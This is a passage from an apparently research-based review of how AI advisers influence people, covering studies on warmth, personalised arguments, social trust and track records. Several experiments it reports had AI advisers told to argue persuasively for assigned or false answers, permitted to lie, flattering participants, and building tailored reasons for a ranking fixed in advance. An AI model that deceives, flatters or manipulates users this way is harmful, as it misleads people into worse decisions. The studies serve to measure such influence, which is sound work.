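The same researchers found a different result when the chatbot gave wrong answers to factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

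People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's, which is the clearest evidence that a warm style can increase harmful reliance. Access to a search engine did not remove the problem. Some people checked everything and others nothing. Whether they checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not.

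The researchers think warmth mattered in the quiz but not in the flood vote because it sways people mainly when they are uncertain, and uncertainty mattered little in the flood task, where a wrong vote had no personal consequences. That explanation is weak, because mistakes had little consequence in the quiz either, which paid £0.10 for each question answered. Participants also could not have been sure about the flood defences, since the city was fictional.

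The two tasks also differ in how much participants had to evaluate. The flood assistant gave three reasons with each answer, and participants could compare them with the experts' view. In the quiz, people had to accept or reject a single fact, and anyone who didn't look it up had few cues besides the chatbot's manner. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, but no experiment has varied both the amount of argument and the warmth.

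Warmth could also make the advice less accurate. Yazan and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also cite Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), whose participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. If a developer makes a model friendlier, it may make more mistakes, and users may be more likely to accept them.

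### When personal details change the decision

Tailoring made the plain assistant less influential in the flood experiment, but it made an AI much more influential in another experiment. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the information about them could support any order. Participants then talked with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again.

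For some participants, the AI matched its style to their personality. Extraverts, for example, got messages with exclamation marks and emojis. For others, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, age and values. It might tell someone, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Some participants got both kinds of tailoring and some got neither.

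| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking: arguments tied to their life | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Changed their ranking: style matched to their personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

The difference for personal arguments is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for style was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Personal arguments also moved people's rankings closer to the AI's, not just away from their initial rankings.

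Participants who heard the personal arguments didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct. They did notice the tailoring and said that the AI had influenced them more. Their decisions therefore changed without any detectable change in trust, even though they were aware of the influence. Tailoring changed the order in which people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on their willingness to invest. When participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, the gap between the AI's first choice and its last grew by about 27 points out of 100 with or without the personal arguments.

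The two experiments probably got conflicting results because they used personal details differently. In the flood study, an analogy from someone's hobby made the argument more familiar but had no bearing on whether the budget was too high. In the investment study, the details included age and income, which are real reasons to prefer one investment over another, so people were responding to what looked like better arguments for their own case.

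But Rahman and colleagues had assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant, so the AI would have found personal reasons for any of the six possible orders. A good mentor who knows a student's circumstances adapts the recommendation to them, whereas this AI adapted only the justification. The student with two job offers could find it hard to tell the difference, because both kinds of advice come with reasons that mention their debts, family and ambitions. The student could check by asking the chatbot to argue for the other job using the same facts. If the second argument is as convincing as the first, the personal details give little support to either.

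### Does it help if the AI seems to have feelings?

A warm style may lead people to think that an AI has feelings. In the preregistered study *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate from 1 to 100 how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The average rating was 12 for the ten states related to experience, such as happiness and fear, and 59 for the ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning.

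Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. These choices actually came from earlier participants, so they were right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants were on their own. When the choice differed from theirs, participants switched to it in 58% of cases, and their accuracy didn't improve.

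People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took slightly less. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice and, if anything, followed it a little less. If the researchers had only asked about trust, they would have concluded that seeming conscious makes an AI more influential.

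Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. The study can't show this, because the researchers measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT and didn't change them. People who think ChatGPT feels fear may differ from others in many ways. The task may also matter. Feelings don't help an adviser compare the populations of Colombia and Germany, but someone seeking advice on a divorce might want an adviser that seems to have feelings.

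The study does support the last step in the chain, because people who said they trusted ChatGPT more on the task took more of its advice, with a correlation of 0.58. They rated their trust at the end of the experiment, so these ratings have the same weakness as those in the flood study.

### Where the chain breaks

Warmth makes people feel at least slightly closer to an AI, and trust correlates with reliance. But the kind of trust that goes with reliance is belief that the adviser is capable or honest, and closeness seems to do little to strengthen that belief. Personal topics made Kadambi and colleagues' participants feel closer to the chatbot but not trust it more, and affective empathy had the same effect. Warmth did increase reliance in the quiz, but nobody has shown that it did so through closeness.

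Yazan and colleagues suggest that users may resist a warm chatbot because they suspect flattery, since praise and personal references can signal an intent to persuade. Participants rated the plain assistant as the most honest, which slightly supports this idea, but the differences were not significant. The assistant that combined praise with personal references should have aroused the most suspicion, yet it persuaded more than those that used only one. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt manipulated, which would have been the simplest test. DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that an explicit warning about bias reduces an AI's influence, but a cheerful greeting is a much weaker warning.

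Another possibility is that the experiments didn't create real warmth. An emoji at the end of a bullet point about flood barriers does little to convey care, and it gives people less to go on than the stories that swayed the health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study. Yazan and colleagues also cite evidence that smiling emoticons make people look less competent in formal settings. The neutral assistants were rated above the middle of the warmth scale, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a slightly effusive one. This could explain why warmth failed to help, but not why tailoring without any emojis did just as much harm. The researchers also wonder whether the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made each answer about 21 words longer. But the analogies lengthened the warm assistant's answers by as much and did no harm there.

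The most serious limitation is that all these experiments took place in a single session, and the fast friends exchange lasted about 15 minutes. Closeness that grows over months of conversation may influence people in ways that a friendly greeting can't, but few researchers have followed users for even the four weeks that Kirk and colleagues did. Colombatto and colleagues' data contain one hint about longer use. People who used companion apps such as Replika more often were more inclined to think ChatGPT was conscious, but they took less of its advice about populations. They may differ in other ways from people who don't use such apps, and nobody tested whether they would take advice about their own lives from the companion they talk to every day.

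## Are people who trust others more open to AI influence, or less?

Suppose a chatbot recommends the start-up to two students with the same job offers. One thinks most people can be trusted, and the other thinks anyone who gives career advice wants something in return. Researchers have made opposite predictions about which student the chatbot will influence more.

The spillover hypothesis is that trust in other people extends to AI. The trusting student should then also trust the chatbot more, because they are used to accepting things they can't check and may trust the people who build and regulate AI. The substitution hypothesis is that people turn to AI because they distrust other people. If so, the suspicious student should follow the chatbot more, since a machine may seem unbiased, with nothing to gain.

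In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) connect these predictions to a wider disagreement about how people treat machines. If people respond to computers with the habits they learned from dealing with each other, those who trust people more should also trust AI more. If they have separate habits for machines, they can distrust people and still trust AI.

### What would tell the two apart?

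Most researchers survey people and correlate their trust in others with their trust in AI. A positive correlation suggests that trust in people extends to AI (spillover), and a negative one suggests that people who distrust others trust AI instead (substitution), but neither shows who is more influenced by AI. Musso and Kappes found that an AI's investment advice influenced people who distrusted AI as much as it influenced anyone else. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but still tended to move their moral judgements towards the AI's advice.

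A better test would measure people's social trust, give them all the same advice under either an AI's name or a person's, and record the weight of advice. The hypotheses predict different results for people with higher social trust:

| Hypothesis | Weight given to AI advice | Weight given to human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Higher | Higher |
| Substitution | Lower | Higher |
| Trust in AI is separate | No different | Higher |

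Even this test couldn't show that social trust was the cause, because trusting people differ from suspicious people in other ways, such as income and education. To show causation, researchers would have to change people's trust, for example by having a partner treat them fairly or unfairly in a trust game before they receive the advice. It's also possible that one hypothesis is true of some people and the other is true of others, in which case the average correlation might be close to zero.

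### Students who distrust adults, peers and priests

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who distrust human advisers rely on AI instead because it seems more neutral or competent, which they call "deferred trust". In their study, 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia, with an average age of 19, rated their trust in AI, voice assistants, peers, adults and priests. The students then read 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone, and chose one of the five as a guide for each.

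Students chose an adult 35% of the time, AI 28% and a peer 25%. They mostly preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict who would choose AI in three situations where it was popular. In all three, students with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

The models predicted these choices poorly. Given one random student who chose AI and one who didn't, the chance that a model scored the first higher averaged 0.61, 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations, where a coin toss would give 0.5. The researchers emphasise average precision, which was between 0.86 and 0.88. But that measure is high whenever most people make the same choice, and the reported results imply that about 80% of the students chose AI in each situation. Guessing "AI" every time would have been right about 80% of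 the time, while the models were right between 61% and 71% of the time. The evidence for deferred trust in each situation therefore depends on comparing about 11 students who chose something else with the other 44.

Part of the result also comes from the design of the task. Students had to choose exactly one guide, so those who avoided adults had to choose something else more often, and that would sometimes be AI even if they trusted AI no more than other students did. We also can't tell from the study whether AI would have influenced the students, because they received no advice.

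Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas draw on an earlier and larger study by Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, 676 Americans each saw a social media post and learned whether a moderation system had flagged it as hate speech or as suicidal, and whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision. People who trusted others less trusted the AI's decisions more, apparently because they thought machines were accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Experienced technology users trusted the AI less because they believed machines miss the nuances of language.

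People who distrust other people may be unusually likely to trust AI instead when the task is content moderation, because human moderators are often suspected of political bias and a machine seems to avoid that problem. But someone who distrusts people's politics might still prefer a person's advice about a job or a divorce.

### What surveys of individuals find

Most of the other surveys of individuals point to spillover. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK in November 2024. It asked them to rate their trust in AI, other people, the government and university scientists from 1 to 7. The last three rows of the table show how much higher trust in AI was for each extra point of another kind of trust, after adjusting for the other two kinds and for age, gender, education, politics, finances and willingness to take risks.

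| | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 |
| Average trust in other people | 3.12 | 3.52 |
| Extra trust in AI per point of trust in other people | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Extra trust in AI per point of trust in government | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Extra trust in AI per point of trust in university scientists | 0.29 | 0.14 |

In both countries, people who trusted others more also trusted AI more. The effect is small, since the most and least trusting people would differ by only about 0.6 points in their trust in AI. Trust in government predicted trust in AI somewhat better, perhaps because people expect governments to regulate AI.

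Montag and his colleagues originally found no link between trust in people and trust in AI. Montag told PsyPost that the two "seem to be very different topics" (*Neuroimaging study finds trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence*). Later surveys by Montag, Becker and Li (2024), reported in *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, did find positive correlations among 535 people in Singapore and 954 in Germany. But the two kinds of trust shared only about 4% to 11% of their variance, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.33.

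Among 577 people in China and the United States, Zhang and colleagues also found that trust in AI correlated positively with trust in family and close friends, in more distant acquaintances and in strangers. They also asked how often people had been deceived and how much it had affected them. In China, those who reported more deception trusted chatbots and other software slightly less, and in the United States there was no clear link. Neither result suggests that disappointment with other people leads to trust in AI.

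In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a Swiss survey of 923 adults, Michel and Siegrist (2026) found that people with more trust in strangers had slightly less trust in AI. People with more trust in the authorities that regulate AI and the companies that provide it tended to trust AI more. Michel and Siegrist had predicted both results. They reasoned that people who trust others see less need to replace them with machines.

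But the people who trusted strangers more also scored lower on *distrust* of AI, measured by statements such as "AI can intentionally do bad things". Michel and Siegrist suggest that trusting people don't expect programmers to build harmful AI. A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions. Both of the paper's example items about trust in people are negative, such as "You can't trust strangers anymore". People who tend to agree with any statement would score low on trust in people but high on both trust and distrust of AI, and enough of them would produce the pattern that surprised the researchers.

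Answering habits could also create a positive correlation where none exists. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in AI and trust in people on similar scales, so people who favour high numbers would appear to trust both more. With relationships this weak, a small bias of either kind could make a large difference to the results.

### Why comparisons between countries point the other way

Comparing countries gives more support to the idea that trust in AI substitutes for trust in people. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combines the World Values Survey with a global survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across 38 countries, trust in AI tended to be higher where people trusted each other less, with a correlation of −0.346. The paper concludes that AI can compensate for people and institutions that seem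 untrustworthy.

A correlation between countries doesn't show how individuals within them behave. In Pickering and colleagues' data, Japan has less trust in people and more trust in AI than the UK does, as substitution predicts. Yet within each country, people who trust others more also trust AI more. Based on the within-country results, the difference in social trust alone would make average trust in AI about 0.04 points higher in the UK than in Japan, but it is 0.93 points lower. Other differences between the two countries must explain the gap. For example, people in Japan were more optimistic about AI and less frightened of it.

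Distrust of institutions seems to be linked to less openness to AI in some cases and more in others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a study from Taiwan and cross-national research in which people with little trust in institutions also trusted AI less. However, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people from more corrupt countries showed a greater preference for algorithms over human decision-makers.

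These results are compatible because trusting an AI is different from preferring it to a person. The trusting student might rate the lecturer's trustworthiness at 6 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 4, while the suspicious student might rate them at 2 and 3. The suspicious student would then trust the chatbot less than the trusting student does but still choose it over the lecturer. A survey of their trust in AI would show spillover, while a task that made them choose an adviser, like the Colombian one, would show substitution. This can't explain every conflict, since Molina and Sundar found substitution in ratings of AI alone.

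### Attachment anxiety and AI advice

Social trust mostly concerns strangers, but people often take advice from those they know. Zhang and colleagues' participants trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. American participants trusted chatbots and similar software about as much as ordinary friends and distant relatives, while Chinese participants trusted the software more than they trusted either group. A person's close relationships might therefore affect their openness to AI more than their view of people in general does.

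Psychologists call people's expectations of close relationships attachment styles. People high in attachment anxiety want closeness and fear rejection, while people high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable being close to others or depending on them. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) tested how these styles affect advice-taking. In the first experiment, 196 people in China estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw an estimate from either an AI or a human and gave a final answer.

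People with more attachment anxiety gave more weight to the AI's advice, but anxiety made no significant difference to the weight they gave human advice. Attachment avoidance was not linked to a preference for either. In a second experiment, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 248 people to a task meant to make them feel temporarily secure, anxious or avoidant, and found the same pattern. Random assignment makes it more plausible that anxiety itself increases reliance on AI, though a brief task is very different from years of fearing rejection.

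These experiments are more informative than the surveys because they measured influence instead of attitudes. The results don't fit the idea that anxious people simply replace human advice with AI advice, which would mean taking less from humans as well as more from AI. Avoidant people showed no preference for AI advice, although their reluctance to depend on others would seem to make them the most likely to use it as a substitute. Shu and colleagues suggest that anxious people find AI appealing because it seems objective and can't reject them. They also warn that anxious people might adopt an AI's mistakes, though relying more on its advice could improve their answers if the AI is accurate. It is also unclear why a fear of rejection would matter when the advice is a stranger's estimate of somebody's weight.

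### Teenagers who prefer a chatbot that cares

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied the appeal of a friend-like chatbot to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, who each took part with a parent. Everyone read two conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, a "relational" chatbot says that it cares and will always be there to listen. In the other, a "transparent" chatbot is supportive but mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings. Both encourage the student to speak to the group again.

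Among those who stated a preference or liked both equally, 67% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. The figures for parents, choosing for their child, were 53% and 29%. Adolescents felt much closer to the relational chatbot (3.62 versus 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 versus 3.64), but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker relationships and more distress. The table gives their average scores on standard questionnaires, where 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents rated family relationships, and the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety.

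| | Preferred the relational chatbot | Preferred the transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had weaker relationships with other children than those who liked both equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

These results fit the idea that people use technology to make up for support they lack elsewhere, but they don't show that weak relationships cause the preference. An anxious temperament could both strain an adolescent's relationships and make reassurance more appealing. Using companion chatbots could also harm relationships, although the main differences in relationships and anxiety remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for whether the adolescents had used companion apps.

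The preference is also a poor way to identify vulnerable adolescents. Two-thirds of those who expressed a view shared it, and their average scores were within about six points of the norm. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, so the comparison depends heavily on a small and perhaps unusually secure group. The adolescents also read somebody else's conversation and received no advice themselves. Kim and colleagues measured which chatbot the adolescents found more appealing, and a more appealing chatbot may or may not have more influence.

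### Fear of judgement is different from distrust

People can also avoid a human adviser they trust. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes the three experiments on embarrassment mentioned earlier, which Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang ran.

In one experiment, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Some read that it came from unavoidable medical bills, and others that it came from frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. In another experiment, with 744 people, the researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were. People chose the AI if it seemed skilled enough or the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their qualifications.

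In the remaining experiment, participants described a real embarrassing problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time with a human and 15% of the time with an AI. The researchers conclude that people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged.

Distrusting an adviser means doubting that their advice will be competent or well-meant, but a person who fears judgement may expect excellent advice and still not want the adviser to know why they need it. If the student with two job offers had exaggerated their experience to the engineering firm, they might ask the chatbot instead of the lecturer because they respect the lecturer and want to keep the lecturer's good opinion. Fear of judgement may therefore be strongest with a mentor, whom the student will meet again, and weaker with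 an anonymous expert, whereas distrust would probably be stronger with the expert.

Distrust and shame should also affect influence differently. A student who distrusts the lecturer should discount the lecturer's advice even when they didn't ask for it. A student who is only ashamed could willingly follow the advice if there were a way to get it without confessing. Shame mainly affects whom people ask and what they disclose, as it did for the scolded health worker in Rajasthan.

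The remedies also differ. A good record of past advice might reduce distrust, but it wouldn't make a confession less embarrassing. One recommendation is that human advisers tell clients they won't judge them. AI loses its advantage if people think a human will read what they write. People who speak more frankly could also get better advice, since an adviser who doesn't know the cause of a problem may recommend the wrong solution.

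### Who is most open to AI influence?

How much people trust others probably predicts little about how open they are to AI influence. In surveys by Montag and colleagues, trust in people and trust in AI correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.33. Colombatto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between trusting ChatGPT on a task and taking its advice. If trust in people affected advice-taking only through trust in AI, and both figures held for the same people, trust in people would correlate with taking AI advice at about 0.12 to 0.19 and account for 1% to 4% of the variation in it. The correlation would be close to zero if Musso and Kappes are right that distrust of AI doesn't reduce its influence.

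Knowing about AI doesn't clearly protect people from its influence either. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied more on the assistant. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that people who knew more about AI and used it more also trusted it more, while Molina and Sundar found that experienced technology users trusted it less.

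Differences between people may also matter less than differences between AI systems. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 19 possible influences on trust in AI among 2,187 people in China. The AI's characteristics, especially its warmth and competence, affected trust more than characteristics of the person or the situation did.

The best direct evidence that AI influences some people more is for those with high attachment anxiety, although it comes from two experiments on guessing someone's weight. The evidence also shows that embarrassment about a problem makes people more likely to choose an AI adviser, but not that they give its advice more weight. AI could still influence them more if they ask nobody else. For adolescents, the only evidence is a correlation between weak relationships and the kind of chatbot they find appealing.

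None of these studies measured social trust and then compared how closely people followed the same advice from an AI and from a person. Until a study does, knowing whether the two students feel able to ask the lecturer for help may be more useful than knowing whether they think most people can be trusted.

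## Do people notice when an AI adviser does not deserve trust?

A lecturer's or chatbot's track record helps the student with two job offers only if the student finds out which past advice was wrong. In four experiments with more than 3,500 conversations in total, Jones and colleagues tested whether people's reliance on an AI depends on its track record.

### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers each and rated their confidence. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many had counter-intuitive answers. For example, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it also moves forward). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

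Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

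| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after a perfect record | Switched after a half-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participants confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
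| 4: participants confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participants confident, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive in Experiment 3, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the two advisers differed greatly in how persuasive they were. Experiment 3 is the best evidence that feedback made the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

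Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In Experiment 1, 61% of them still followed an adviser after learning that it had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, but they calculated this from participants' confidence and had no group that simply answered twice. *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* describes earlier research that may help explain the result, suggesting that people find following advice rewarding in itself and can favour it over their own experience even when the advice is wrong.

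Feedback also made a reliable adviser more dangerous when it stopped being reliable. In Experiment 3, participants began the fifth conversation with a correct answer and, on average, 95% confidence in it. An AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 67% of them to abandon that answer. Following an adviser with such a record is sensible, but the record is useful evidence only if the adviser keeps behaving in the same way.

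### Why the bad record went unnoticed

People who never learn the right answers can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain why this can work. Suppose a person answers two-option questions correctly with probability *p*, an adviser does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

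probability of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the person is right 71% of the time, an adviser with 80% accuracy will agree with them on about 63% of questions, and one with 60% accuracy on about 54%. Over many questions, the person could notice the difference. But if the person is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with them on half the questions, however accurate it is.

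Participants in the conversation experiments received no feedback. The researchers picked two questions that each participant had got right and two that they had got wrong, so every adviser agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Participants could therefore recognise a bad adviser only by its arguments.

Participants did recognise some bad arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet those who had resisted the false answers relied on the adviser just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least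 90% confidence were wrong.

Across the experiments, AI advisers had an advantage when they argued for the truth, but it was only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, compared with about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People therefore noticed false arguments mainly on questions where they already felt sure, and they are less likely to seek advice on those.

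Earlier research found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but a wrong answer to a question about a balloon looks as plausible as the right one. An AI can also explain away an answer that seems odd.

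People often find out late, or never, whether real-life advice was good, as with the student's choice of job. The lecturer may at least have watched other graduates take similar jobs.

### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4, participants relied heavily on the AI before it had any record, although trust in a mentor is supposed to grow as the mentor proves reliable. When the AI disagreed with them on the first question, 83% adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After the AI had given four correct answers, 90% did so, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up as the AI proves reliable.

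The evidence that trust falls after mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it never grows. An adviser that starts at 83% has little room to improve. That starting figure was also inflated, because the AI was arguing for the truth in most of the first conversations but in only about half of the last ones. A second comparison therefore started from the group in which the AI was equally likely to be assigned a right or wrong first answer. There, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%, a significant increase, though a third version of the test was inconclusive. A good record probably increases trust in an AI, but by less than a bad record reduces it.

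This asymmetry also appears with human advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust in an AI, but later corrections partly restored it.

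### Why only the AI gained from a good record

Experiment 4 paired some participants with GPT-5 and others with another participant who had the same instructions. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed from the start, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% when the adviser was human.

The AI also gained much more from a good record than human advisers did. On the fifth question, it persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after one that was half right. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is odd, because participants had learned that both kinds of adviser were equally accurate.

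The human advisers' explanations may be the reason. These advisers were paid strangers. The researchers assigned them answers at random, and nearly half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A participant who then learned that this adviser had been right might reasonably have thought the adviser was just lucky.

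Participants' ratings fit that explanation. They thought that human and AI advisers with perfect records had made similarly few mistakes. But when asked how likely they would be to follow their adviser in real life, on a scale from 1 to 7, those with an AI answered 5.4 and those with a human 4.3. The researchers hadn't told participants which kind of adviser they had, and 53% of those with a human thought it was an AI. Whether participants believed their adviser was a human or an AI made no detectable difference to how often they were persuaded, so a bias against human advisers is unlikely to explain the result.

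A mentor who understood the subject could explain a correct answer properly and might gain as much from a good record as the AI did. The experiment shows only that strangers who often don't know the answer get little credit for being right.

The human advisers were less persuasive than the AI, and this sometimes protected people from false answers. On the fifth question, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. They did worst, at 26%, with false answers that they had themselves rejected at the start. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with falsehoods. Its 15-point gap was smaller than the human advisers' 32-point gap, but the study was too small to show that this difference was real.

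### Trust in an adviser or in a signal?

A driver relies on a fuel gauge because it has been right before, and people might rely on an AI for the same reason, without believing that it means well. Psychologists use the term "cue validity" for how well a signal predicts the truth. On this interpretation, feedback teaches people how often the AI's answers are correct, and personal trust plays no part.

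To test this, the researchers gave some participants in Experiment 3 a single line stating which answer was correct, attributed to "the LLM Assistant", with no reasons and no conversation. These hints persuaded participants 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. Hints were also more persuasive when the assistant had a good record. When participants received feedback, they followed 25% of hints from an always-right assistant and 6% from an always-wrong one.

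The researchers' planned test found no significant difference between the effect of a good record in conversation and its effect with hints. The gap in success rates between a perfect record and an always-wrong one was 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 with hints, but the test compared odds, which differed less. Calculated from the raw percentages, a perfect record multiplied the odds of success by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints. The record mattered more in conversation on a second measure, the change in participants' confidence, but that result was barely significant.

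Cue validity can therefore explain why people relied more on an AI with a good record, but the experiment doesn't rule out that conversation also builds something more personal. The simplest version of this idea doesn't explain why participants made little use of the human advisers' answers, which were just as good a signal as the AI's. People seem to consider the quality of the explanation as well as the record.

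### Mistaken or dishonest?

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 for having made errors and 5.9 for having been told to argue for wrong answers. It had been told to mislead them and could otherwise have answered correctly. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

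The ratings can also be read more favourably. Participants rated the two explanations separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, and they evidently thought deception quite likely. They also had little evidence to go on. An adviser that guessed would get all four two-option questions wrong about once in 16 attempts, and an honest one with common misconceptions might do so more often.

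An ignorant adviser and a dishonest one call for different responses. Someone who thinks the chatbot is merely ignorant about company shares can still use it for other subjects. But if it serves someone else's interests, its good record on harmless questions is a poor guide to its advice where those interests conflict with the user's.

Participants also followed advisers they had a low opinion of. In Experiment 1, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser's recommendations in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although most had just adopted its final answer. In Experiment 2, participants without feedback thought the always-wrong adviser had been wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed both equally.

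### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in each conversation. AI advisers flattered participants in about a third of conversations, for example by praising their logic. When the AI flattered them in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have praised people who already sounded receptive. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive, so an AI doesn't need flattery to succeed.

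In these experiments, people who scored one standard deviation above average on need for cognition, a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were about four percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right but were no better at resisting the adviser.

Arguing back sometimes exposed a false answer. When GPT-4.5 had to defend one, it conceded more often to participants who had disagreed at the start than to those who had agreed. It conceded more than half the time when defending a false answer about how fast a sourdough starter grows, which is hard to defend consistently. But GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The questions used with GPT-5 left out some of the hardest answers to defend, but the change of model probably mattered too. Users can't count on an AI to back down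 when it is wrong.

### Too little reliance on good advice

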